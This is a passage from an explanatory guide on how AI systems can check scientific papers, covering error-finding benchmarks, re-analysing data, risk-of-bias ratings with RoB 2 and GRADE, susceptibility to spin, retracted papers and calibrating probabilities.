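Planting errors in papers avoids some of the arguments about what counts as a match. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two AI models alter papers accepted at a machine-learning conference so that a key claim no longer held, producing 713 pairs of papers and errors. In five other runs, leading models then listed the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage in its top three in 19.2% of cases and in its top ten in 39.1%. A reader who checked all ten of GPT-5's passages in every paper would read about 26 passages for each planted error found.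 The test covers only machine-learning papers, and errors planted by a model may differ from those people make.

Newer systems appear to do much better, at least in mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a paper into sections and spends more computing time on the difficult ones. Separate AI agents examine each section with access to the full paper, and another agent combines their reports and searches the web to catch invented references or theorems.

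Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on 26 SPOT papers containing 29 errors in equations or proofs. The tool found 89.7% of the errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% with a single request. Neither figure is comparable with o3's 21.1% on the full test, because the subset leaves out the image errors that o3 could not find and the grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The comparison between the tool and the single request is fairer, since both were tested on the same papers with the same grader, but it includes no false-alarm rate for either.

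Google also offered the tool to authors before they submitted papers to two computer science conferences. The tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors answered a survey. Among respondents, 11.6% at the theory conference and 35.4% at the machine-learning conference said it had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Only 55.8% and 64.8%, respectively, considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer, and the tool then ran on an older model.

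### How often a flag is right

Most of a checker's flags can be wrong even if it finds half of all serious errors and wrongly flags only 10% of sound papers. Suppose it reads 1,000 papers, of which 100 contain a serious error. It flags 50 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 sound papers, so only 50 of its 140 flags (36%) are right.

A flag multiplies the odds of a serious error by only 5. A pass is also weak evidence. Of the 860 papers that the checker passes, 50 still contain a serious error, so a pass lowers the probability of one only from 10% to about 6%.

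| Change to the example | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 140 | 36% |
| The checker finds 90% of errors | 90 of 180 | 50% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of sound papers | 50 of 59 | 85% |
| Only 20 of the 1,000 papers have a serious error | 10 of 108 | 9% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more here than finding more errors, because sound papers greatly outnumber flawed ones. We can learn little from the error-finding tests about false alarms on sound papers, because every paper in them contains a known or planted error. In Zhang and Abernethy's test, o3 listed an average of 4.8 problems per paper, out of a maximum of five. If it did the same for sound papers, it would flag nearly all of them, and a flag would be no evidence that a paper is flawed.

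A reader has to judge each reported problem by its content. A reader can check a claim that t(38) = 2.05 does not give p = 0.02 in a minute, but an expert may need days to check a claim that the proof of the main theorem has a gap. A system can make its reports more useful by quoting the passage, showing the calculation, and looking for an innocent explanation before reporting a problem.

### Running the analysis again

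The data are needed to find out whether a column was mislabelled or someone left people out without saying so, because arithmetic cannot reveal either problem. A re-analysis of the breathing study would have four steps.

1. Extract the claim and the details needed to test it: the memory score, the two groups, the 40 people, the t-test, and the published results of 0.67 and 0.04.
2. Match those details to the columns in the data file, decide what to do about missing scores, then write and run the code.
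3. Compare the results with the published ones, starting with the number of people, because a wrong sample can change everything else.
4. Trace any difference to its cause. Suppose the file contains 41 people and gives a difference of 0.60 with p = 0.06. Removing one person who arrived late restores the published numbers. The system has then found an unreported exclusion on which the significant result depends.

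Kubota and colleagues automated this process with GPT-5.2 and tried it on a 1996 sociology paper that used public survey data to study the kinds of music Americans dislike. The system wrote code, scored how closely its output matched the published table, and revised the code up to 100 times. An early attempt treated most people's answers about Hispanic ethnicity as missing, which cut one analysis to 37 people and reversed the direction of two results. The best attempt at that table came close but did not match exactly. For example, it gave −0.332 instead of −0.322 for the relation between education and the number of musical styles disliked, and it used 758 people instead of 787.

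The automated system produced three tables and a figure for about $55. Two students on the research team did the same job by hand in about 45 hours, with results of similar quality. The original paper did not explain how its author had identified Hispanic respondents, so both analyses had to rely on guesswork.

A system that keeps changing its analysis until the output matches the published numbers may get there by a method the original researchers never used. The students also noticed a temptation to force a fit. A match on the first attempt is therefore better evidence than a match on the eightieth, and a system should report how many attempts it made.

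### How often human analysts get the same result

Any score for an AI system needs a human comparison, because people often fail to reproduce published results too. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers in the SCORE programme. Data were available for only about a quarter of the papers (54% in political science and 3% in education), so for most papers a checker has only the printed numbers to work with.

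Analysts assessed 143 datasets, including some they had to rebuild from public sources. According to the published abstract, 53.6% of the papers were precisely reproducible and 73.5% were at least approximately reproducible. A reproduction counted as approximate if the effects came within 15% of the published values, or the p-values within 0.05. The margin for p-values is generous, since a result could move from 0.04 to 0.08 and still qualify.

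Success depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with. The accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones, gives this breakdown:

| What the analysts had | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| The authors' data only | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Only the original sources of the data | 11.0% | 38.1% |

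Authors who share their code may also be more careful, so the missing code and data may not explain the whole difference. Still, a paper seldom describes every decision in its analysis, and an analyst without the code has to guess the rest.

Running a paper's original code again will repeat any error it contains. Kubota and colleagues recall an influential 2010 paper by the economists Reinhart and Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90% of national income to much slower growth. A later re-analysis found a spreadsheet error, selective exclusion of data and an unusual method of weighting countries. Correcting these problems substantially weakened the result. To catch such errors, an AI system with access to the code should read it and also write its own version from the paper's description.

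Even correct code implements only one way to analyse the data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five researchers independently re-analysed the data behind each of 100 studies to test one claim from that study. Other researchers assessed whether the new analyses were statistically appropriate. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* compares the re-analyses with the originals for 82 of these studies. The average effect across a study's re-analyses was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect in 28% of studies and within 0.20 in 66%. The re-analyses supported the original conclusion in 83%.

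So reasonable analysts often agreed on the direction of an effect but not its size. The robustness study concludes that nobody should assume a result from one analysis would hold under other reasonable choices. For the breathing study, those choices might include whether to adjust for age, how to score partly correct answers, and whether to include the person who arrived late.

### How well AI systems re-analyse data

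*Automated reproducibility assessments* (June 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and a one-sentence claim for each of 180 SCORE studies, but not the original authors' code. The model had to choose one reasonable analysis, write the code and report the result. It did this five times per study, starting fresh each time. The researchers told it not to copy numbers from the paper and found no sign in its reasoning that it had.

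For 11 studies, no run produced a usable effect size. In the other 169, Claude agreed with the original conclusion in 80% of cases. Its average effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in 24% of studies and within 0.20 in 50%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, an openly available model, came within 0.05 somewhat more often, in 34% and 31% of studies. Both agreed with the original conclusion about as often as Claude did.

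The model's analyses outside the 24% could still be correct. When the original data were unavailable, the researchers supplied data from a replication, which could give a different answer even if both analyses were done perfectly. The claims were also short and left many choices about the analysis open. The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that always answered "the data support the claim" would agree every time.

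The model did better on the 82 studies that human researchers had also re-analysed, where the original data were mostly available. It came within 0.05 of the original result in 40% of them, compared with 28% for the human average, and agreed with the original conclusion in 95%, compared with 83%. The model's instructions may have kept it closer to the paper, while the human researchers were free to choose their own approach, so these figures don't show that it was the better analyst. Its effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published values but only 0.11 with the human re-analyses. A system that stays close to the original paper is more useful for checking whether a result can be reproduced than for checking whether it is robust.

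Yet the model seemed to make little use of the paper's methods section. It came within 0.05 in 24% of all studies with the full paper, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. The researchers suggest that it based its choice of analysis mainly on the claim and the structure of the data. If so, a different result may mean only that the model ran a different analysis, so readers need to see which variables, people and adjustments it used. Telling the model to be supportive or sceptical changed the success rate by only four percentage points.

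The model's own output needs checking as well. In nine runs, a model entered a rank-based statistic of 15 as if it were a z-score, which produced an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations. The researchers caught this because they had planned to inspect any effect larger than 10. They would not have noticed a similar mix-up that turned an effect of 0.3 into 0.6.

A good test should include claims that fail to replicate, because agreeing with the paper is not always the right answer. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) used 39 SCORE replications, including 20 that had met their criteria for success and 19 that had not. The AI agents had to extract the details of the original study, search for suitable new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim had replicated. The researchers supplied the correct new data for the analysis so that a failed search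 would not affect the later steps.

The agents were weakest at finding the data. Of the 19 studies whose data were online, the best agents found all the required sources for only three, although GPT-5 found at least one source for twelve. GPT-5 and o3 did much better at running the analysis, both scoring about 95 out of 100 for getting the code to work and documenting its output.

Working code did not always lead to the right conclusion. GPT-5 agreed with the human team's verdict on 30 of the 39 claims and o3 on 26, even though both had the new data and, in the main test, the human team's code. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two models. Answering "replicated" every time would have matched the human verdict on 20 claims. Some mistakes came from translating code into Python from other languages, which made it more likely to run but sometimes changed the numbers. Agreement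 with the human verdicts fell when GPT-5 had to write the code itself. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better.

Noticing errors in someone else's analysis is a separate skill. Kubota and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI-led teams were substantially worse than human teams at finding errors in data and code, especially when the code ran smoothly but handled the data in a way that made no sense. Such errors produce no error message, so to find them the system has to understand what the code was supposed to do.

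### What a successful or failed re-run means

A successful re-run cannot show that the study was well designed. If the breathing group got livelier instructions, the effect of those instructions is already in the 40 memory scores, and every correct analysis will reproduce it.

The published analysis may also be the wrong one to repeat. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* describes a prominent report that celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, caused less major bleeding than similar drugs over six months. The trial's plan had specified outcomes at one year, and regulatory analyses of those outcomes did not confirm the benefit. A system that correctly repeated the six-month analysis would have missed the problem. AI systems should compare the published analysis with the study's original plan whenever the plan is available.

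Trying many analyses does not help if the data themselves are false. *RobustiPy* presents software for running many alternative analyses and applies it to an experiment on networking and feelings of moral impurity. The published data appear to support the main hypothesis across these analyses. But Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspicious research, had pointed to signs that someone altered the data, and the study was retracted.

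A failed re-run is also ambiguous. The paper may have left out a detail, as the sociology paper did with Hispanic respondents, or the system may have misread a column. A software update may have changed a default setting. The original researchers may also have made a serious mistake. Kubota and colleagues describe studies that used gene activity to guide cancer treatment. A re-analysis found mislabelled and misaligned samples, and these errors invalidated key conclusions and in some cases put patients at risk.

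To help separate these explanations, the system can ask the authors for the missing detail or try each reasonable reading of the methods. If one reading reproduces every number in a table, including those the system was not trying to match, missing detail is the likely cause. If no reading comes close after several independent attempts, an error in the paper becomes more likely, and a person should examine the data and code.

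The size of the discrepancy matters too. If the breathing study gives 0.66 instead of 0.67, the judgement hardly changes. But if it gives 0.30, p rises to about 0.35, and the study no longer offers meaningful evidence that the exercise works, whatever caused the difference.

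## Judging the study design and its likely biases

The breathing study's numbers may be correct even if the exercise does nothing for memory. The difference of 0.67 could have come from how the psychologist formed the two groups, treated them or marked their answers. To judge the design, an AI system has to list such explanations and assess how much of the difference each could account for.

### Questions to ask about a study

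The first question is who decided which people did the exercise. If participants chose for themselves, the breathing group may contain more people who were keen to do well. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the two groups of 20, and the p-value accounts for those but not for differences that come from choice. The person enrolling participants must also not be able to predict the next assignment, a safeguard called allocation concealment. Otherwise a psychologist who knows that the next place is in the breathing group can save it for someone who looks alert.

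Dropouts can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable. Suppose 25 people started the breathing exercise and the five who would have scored lowest dropped out. Even if the exercise had no effect, the remaining 20 would score about 0.35 standard deviations higher on average than the original 25, which is over half of the published difference. An appraiser should compare the number of people assigned with the number analysed.

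The reliability of a finding also depends on what the researchers measured and who did the measuring. Recalling a word list two minutes after the exercise is a narrow test of memory. If the psychologist knew who had done the exercise and had to decide whether "boat" was close enough to "ship", a few generous decisions could make the exercise look more effective than it was. Having a computer mark the test avoids this bias.

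Researchers may also choose the outcome after seeing the results. If the psychologist gave five unrelated memory tests and reported only the best one, a useless exercise would produce at least one significant result 23% of the time instead of 5%. A plan registered before data collection would show which test was meant to be the main outcome.

Even perfect random assignment does not rule out some other explanations. The breathing group may have received livelier instructions, or sitting quietly may have made the other group drowsy. If drowsiness was the cause, the groups would really differ, but only because the comparison group got worse. A third group that went straight to the memory test would help show whether this happened.

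The conclusion can also be broader than the data support. "Breathing exercises improve memory" covers older patients and lasting effects, but the psychologist tested only students, and only soon after the exercise.

### Two formal tools: RoB 2 and GRADE

Many of these questions appear in RoB 2, a tool for rating the risk of bias in randomised trials. It comes from Cochrane, an international non-profit that publishes systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies on a health question and assess them by a fixed method. Assessors apply RoB 2 to one result at a time, in four steps.

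1. Name the result, and decide whether the question is about being assigned to the treatment or about actually following it.
2. Answer a set of signalling questions in each of five areas, such as whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received the treatment. The possible answers run from "yes" to "no", with "no information" as a further option.
3. Follow the tool's rules from those answers to a rating for each area: low risk, some concerns or high risk.
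4. Give an overall rating at least as severe as the worst area. Several areas with some concerns can add up to high risk.

Suppose the breathing paper reports that a computer drew the groups and that all 40 people finished. The psychologist ran every session, marked the tests by hand and registered no plan. An assessor might rate the study like this:

| RoB 2 area | What is known about the breathing study | Rating |
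|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | A computer drew the groups, but the paper doesn't mention who could see the list | Some concerns |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | No information on whether both groups got equally lively instructions | Some concerns |
| Missing outcome data | All 40 people took the test | Low risk |
| Measurement of the outcome | The psychologist knew the groups and judged partly correct answers | Some concerns |
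| Selection of the reported result | No registered plan to compare with the paper | Some concerns |

One assessor could reasonably rate this study "some concerns" overall, and another could rate it "high risk". Either rating means that bias could have distorted the result, but doesn't establish that it did or by how much.

GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of all the evidence on one outcome, and it has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers can then lower it, by one or two levels at a time, for five reasons:

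- risk of bias in the studies
- inconsistency, when results differ and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, when the people, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question
- imprecision, when the studies are small or the margin of error is wide
- publication bias, when studies that found nothing are probably missing

If the breathing study were the only evidence, the certainty rating would start at high. It would drop one level for risk of bias and another for imprecision, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 1.31 standard deviations, or from almost no effect to a very large one. Certainty would then be low for a claim about students, and indirectness would reduce it to very low for a claim about patients in their seventies. The rating would not drop for inconsistency, because there would be no other studies to compare, but that would not make the finding more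 reliable.

### How AI risk-of-bias ratings compare with human ones

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of 200 trials by four models from early 2025 with published human ratings. Kappa was between 0.27 and 0.39 with the older version of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, but with the newer version, RoB 2, it was between 0.06 and 0.13, which is close to chance.

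Trained human reviewers do little better with RoB 2, typically reaching 0.15 to 0.20, according to Nyrhi and colleagues. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), three experienced reviewers rated 46 trials that Cochrane had already rated, and their ratings differed significantly from Cochrane's. When a model's rating differs from a published one, the published one may be wrong.

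*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with two sets of human ratings for 50 trials. One set came from published reviews and the other from a panel that had not seen the reviewers' ratings. The panel and the reviewers gave the same overall rating to 54% of the trials. o3 matched the panel on 46% and the reviewers on 36%.

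The model was also the strictest, rating 34% of trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the review authors. It often flagged different trials from the panel, giving a high-risk rating to 5 of the 11 trials that the panel considered high risk and to 12 of the other 39. The panel considered 29% of the trials that o3 flagged to be high risk, compared with 22% of all trials. These figures are rough because there were only 50 trials. Strictness alone might be a virtue, since the panel was also stricter than the review authors. A different threshold could correct excessive strictness, but flagging the wrong trials is harder to fix.

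Part of the difficulty is that RoB 2 requires judgement about what probably happened. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models reached over 85% accuracy with a simpler instrument that mostly requires finding explicit statements in the text. RoB 2 also requires documents outside the paper, and the models tested by Nyrhi and colleagues failed to retrieve trial protocols even after identifying the registration numbers. Those models ran in a basic chat mode, so a system with working search should do better. But supplying the human rating for selective reporting, the area that depends most on the protocol, did not improve overall agreement.

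The models' ratings also varied between attempts. When Nyrhi and colleagues repeated the RoB 2 assessments in new sessions, kappa between a model's two attempts was only 0.34 to 0.52. A single rating from one of these models is therefore weak evidence, even of how the same model would rate the study again.

AI systems are also weak at finding what a paper leaves out. CONSORT is a checklist of what the report of a randomised trial should contain. It covers reporting rather than design, but a bias rating may depend on a missing detail. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models with experts at checking 150 trial reports against 37 items. The highest kappa was 0.28. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts on 80.6% of items, but a system that marked every item as properly reported would have matched them on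 about 70%.

He and colleagues also calculated F1 scores, which combine recall and precision and have a maximum of 1. The better models scored above 0.85 on properly reported items, but the best score on missing or inadequately reported items was 0.385. If a report didn't mention changes to the methods, models often marked that item as "not applicable", whereas the experts counted it as an omission. Models also took a description of the random draw as proof of allocation concealment. In the breathing study, that mistake would change the first rating in the table from "some concerns" to "low risk".

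Models can also be too lenient with other checklists. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (2026) describes two comparisons in which models gave clinical guidelines higher quality scores than human appraisers did, partly because the models assumed compliance where details were missing. The same kind of system may therefore be harsh or lenient depending on the checklist, and a harsh rating doesn't prove that it read carefully.

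A more useful output gives the answer to each signalling question with the passage that supports it, so that a reader can check the answer. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that works this way. A model drafts the answers and finds the evidence, and a person corrects them.

### Drawing conclusions from the same studies as experts

Appraising a study's design is useful only if it affects the conclusion. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested this with MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome compares between two treatments, and the possible answers are "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data".

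The models received the studies on which the reviewers had based their conclusion. Of the 329 articles, 114 were full texts and the rest were abstracts. Annotators kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis, so that a reader had enough information to reach the answer.

Of 24 models, DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Models trained to reason at length had no consistent advantage, and extra training on medical text generally lowered accuracy. DeepSeek V3 scored only 32.4% without the articles, so memory explains little of its score. The questions are also hard for people. Three clinicians each answered 20 of them, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 72%.

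The models were less accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain under GRADE. Accuracy also depended on whether the individual studies supported the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, read alone, supported that answer, and 41% of the time when none did. DeepSeek V3 itself judged which answer each study supported, so this gap partly measures the model's consistency with itself. All the models did badly on questions where the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak studies.

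One of the two questions that every model got wrong concerned a trial of daily coronavirus testing in schools as an alternative to isolation. The reviewers considered the effect of testing on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the margin of error was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" without mentioning either problem, and relied on a figure for infections with symptoms when the question was about all infections.

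The other question was whether the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue. In the trial, fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not significantly in the placebo group, so DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug works. But improvements with p = 0.04 in one group and p = 0.08 in the other may be almost the same size. The reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no difference.

Telling the models to grade the evidence did not solve the problem. A second prompt had them summarise each study's design and population, assign a grade from a table of evidence levels, and then answer from the summaries. Accuracy still fell as the certainty of the evidence fell. The prompt helped the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points. One likely reason is that the table ranks studies mainly by type. Nearly all of these studies were randomised trials,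 so the grades could not distinguish a careful trial from one missing a quarter of its data. The summaries may also have left out details that the models needed.

MedEvidence's answer key consists of the reviews' own conclusions, so a model that spots a mistake in a review loses a mark for it. The annotators also recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference". If a small breathing study found p = 0.35 but could not rule out a useful benefit, a model could correctly answer that the effect is uncertain, and MedEvidence might count that as wrong. The 62% therefore measures agreement with experts, which is related to sound judgement but can differ from it, most of all where the evidence is weak. All 24 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may score higher.

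Some search tools do less to weigh study quality. McGill OSS's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* describes an informal test in September 2025 of Consensus, a scientific search tool that shows how many papers answer "yes" or "no" to a question. The display leaned towards "yes" on whether ivermectin can treat cancer, although the accompanying text explained that there was not enough evidence in humans. A simple count gives studies in mice the same weight as trials in patients, whereas GRADE would lower the certainty of the mouse evidence for indirectness.

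### Noticing a flaw without changing the conclusion

When a study has a serious flaw, a model may miss it, or may describe it accurately but ignore it when drawing a conclusion. More knowledge of research methods could help a model notice flaws, but it won't help one that already has the knowledge and doesn't apply it.

The clearest evidence concerns spin, wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on spun and neutral versions of 30 abstracts from cancer trials whose main outcomes were not statistically significant. On average, the models correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time.

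The models then rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. They scored the spun versions 3.38 points higher on average, while human experts had scored them only 0.71 points higher. Even the models that were good at detecting spin raised their scores more than the experts did. They also carried the spin into summaries they wrote for the public.

The two versions sometimes differed in content as well as tone. Some neutral abstracts left out a favourable secondary result or added an unfavourable one, so there was some reason for a model to score them differently. But the experts saw the same differences, and their scores changed much less. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

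Asking models to look for spin before rating the treatment cut the gap from 3.38 to 1.14 points. Telling them the correct answer about spin cut it only to 1.94. In a larger set of 150 abstracts from other fields, looking for spin first helped less. Giving the models their own earlier verdicts on spin didn't help with the question about benefit.

Prestige can also change a verdict when the science stays the same, as Howell and colleagues showed in an experiment on university affiliations. A system can reduce both influences by judging a study from its methods and results, with the authors, journal and conclusions hidden, and reading the abstract last.

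An extreme version of the problem appears when the treatment makes no sense. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 MedEvidence questions and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the studies, with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, often expressed uncertainty about the absurd treatments when they weren't shown the altered studies, but mostly gave the answers that the original trials supported when they were. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, replacing the real treatment raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

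Some models noticed that something was wrong but found a way to make sense of it. When a SIM card had replaced the real treatment, one model suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another model recognised that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment and questioned the article's reliability, but such responses were rare. When the replacement was a poison, up to 80% of answers showed no sign of hesitation.

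This test is partly unfair, because the models were asked what the given studies showed, and an invented word could be the name of a new drug. Accepting a bowling ball as a medicine is harder to defend, because a claim with very low prior odds should remain improbable after one or two ordinary trials. It is more likely that the report was fabricated or corrupted. The models seemed to treat the reported result as conclusive.

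*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) separately scores whether a model recognises that medical advice has changed and whether its answer fully incorporates the change. It tests 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations and reports the gap between the two rates.

The same approach works for the design of a single study. A tester can give a system two versions of the breathing paper that differ in one sentence, so that a computer assigned participants to groups at random in one version and participants chose their own groups in the other. If the system doesn't mention the self-chosen groups, it has missed the flaw. If it criticises them but gives both papers the same probability, it has noticed the flaw but not used it in its estimate. To make this less likely, a system should state which direction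 each flaw would push the result and roughly how far. A system that writes "five dropouts could account for up to 0.35 of the 0.67" has to adjust its conclusion, whereas it could write "attrition is a limitation" and leave the conclusion unchanged.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for reasons such as fabricated data and serious errors, which a careful reading often won't reveal. A system therefore has to look up a paper's status, and many have not done so. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026) tested nine freely available tools, and none handled retracted papers consistently. ChatGPT 5 did best, handling 8 of 15 correctly. Three tools marketed for scientific use, including Consensus, gave no fully correct set of answers.

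In *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), researchers asked three models one question about each of 93 retracted articles on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which article a question referred to, so DeepSeek's low count may reflect a failure to identify the articles rather than better judgement.

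A retraction notice often contains evidence as well as someone else's verdict. If the stated reason is that the psychologist in the breathing study invented half the scores, the study no longer supports the claim at all. If the journal withdrew the paper over an authorship dispute, the 40 scores may be as informative as before. A system should check for a retraction notice and read the reason given before it appraises the design.

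## Turning the evidence into a calibrated probability

An AI system that has checked the breathing study's numbers and appraised its design still has to say how likely the claim is to be true. Bayes' rule gave a range of 13% to 55% before any allowance for bias, and no formula can determine how much to lower it to account for a psychologist marking the tests by hand. The final figure is therefore partly a judgement, and it is useful only if it is calibrated.

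A user can ask a model for a probability, or ask the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. A developer who knows how similar claims turned out can also rescale the model's probabilities, or train the model with a score that rewards honest ones.

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model to write a probability. A language model also calculates a probability for every word it might write next, so another method is to ask it whether a claim is true and read off the probability of the word "true".

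Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, review earlier work on both methods. Large models can be reasonably calibrated on factual questions when researchers read their internal probabilities, but the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant tends to make it overconfident. Letting a model reason before it answers does not reliably improve calibration and can make it worse.

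Written probabilities are also coarse. In tests by Igoe and colleagues, models that wrote their probabilities as text used fewer than 100 different values in 13,056 answers. A model that tends to write round numbers can't show the effect of a minor flaw that should lower a probability from 24% to 22%.

### Asking the same question again

A program can ask a model ten times whether a claim is true and use the share of "true" answers as the probability, so seven out of ten becomes 70%. This works only if the answers vary more on claims the model is more likely to get wrong.

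In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to judge whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research was true or false, repeating the same prompt ten times. The hypotheses came from papers published since 2021, and the researchers used free versions of ChatGPT, according to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*. GPT-3.5 was 76.5% accurate in 2024, and GPT-5 mini was 80% accurate in 2025. Both models were weaker than the leading ones of their time. The lead researcher said in a statement reported by HealthDay (2026) that some hypotheses received five "true" and five "false" answers.

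More than a quarter of the hypotheses received at least one wrong answer in ten, which Cicek and colleagues describe as poor consistency. But most of the mistakes seem to have been repeated on the same hypotheses. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 89% of the hypotheses would have received at least one wrong answer. If the 80% accuracy is an average over all ten answers, almost all the wrong answers were concentrated in little more than a quarter of the hypotheses, which averaged about seven wrong answers each. Taking the majority answer for each hypothesis would have kept most of these mistakes.

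ChatGPT leaned heavily towards "true". When the original researchers had found no significant support for a hypothesis, it was right only 16.4% of the time in 2025, according to *Unstable Intelligence*. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so at most 24% of the hypotheses lacked support, even if it was right about every supported one. Answering "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%. *Unstable Intelligence* adjusts the 80% for chance and reports 60%, but the adjustment assumes that a guesser would be right half the time, so even 60% overstates ChatGPT's performance.

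Repeating a question averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model treats p = 0.04 as a 96% chance that the claim is true, it may endorse the breathing study ten times out of ten. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time about both true and false claims, so that one "true" verdict multiplies the odds by 4. Ten independent "true" verdicts would multiply them by about a million, but ten that all come from the same line of reasoning should multiply them by little more than 4.

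Asking several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Humans vs. LLMs on Open Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Curtis, Dzhaman and colleagues tested five older models on claims from fact-checking sites and science news. OpenAI's o1 called 39% of the true claims false, but only 1% of the false claims true. DeepSeek-R1, from a different company, also leaned towards "false", with error rates of 32% and 7%. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o leaned slightly towards "true". Curtis and colleagues set the models to answer with little randomness, so asking the same model again would probably have repeated its errors. Current models may lean differently, but two of them could still agree because they share a bias.

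### Rescaling and training against known outcomes

Rescaling requires a set of similar claims with known outcomes. One common method, Platt scaling, works with the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The value of b corrects probabilities that are generally too high or too low, and a value of a below 1 makes extreme probabilities more moderate. If half of the claims that a model rates 20% likely turn out to be true, the right correction for those claims multiplies their odds by 4, which raises 20% to 50%. Platt scaling normally keeps the claims in the same order, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. It also needs known outcomes for claims of the same kind, which are scarce in much of science.

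Training changes the model itself. The model states a probability, and a program compares it with the known outcome and gives a reward based on the gap. This encourages honest answers only if exaggerating doesn't raise the model's reward on average.

The Brier score has this property. Let q be the probability that the model really assigns to a claim and p the probability it states. The expected score, where lower is better, is:

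q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can change only the first term in the second line, which is zero only when p equals q. If q is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25, and stating 0% gives 0.30. Without the squaring, the score would be the plain gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Stating 30% would then give 0.42 and stating 0% would give 0.30, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

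Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. It rewards a model for reporting its actual probability estimates, but it can't supply information the model lacks. A model that has no information about individual claims will do best by giving the base rate for all of them.

### A test with biological evidence

Igoe and colleagues, who work at the company Edison Scientific, built a test called EDB-Bio to see how well models turn experimental results into probabilities. Each problem consists of a hypothesis and up to 16 results from other experiments. The model has to estimate the probability that one more experiment, whose result it can't see, will support the hypothesis. The problems come from three sources:

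- Tahoe-100M, a collection of measurements of how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in one type of cell.
- DepMap, a project that disables genes in cancer cells to find out which ones the cells need to grow. The hypothesis is that one type of cell needs a certain gene.
- The GWAS Catalog, a collection of published links between genetic variants and human traits. The hypothesis is that a variant raises or lowers a trait.

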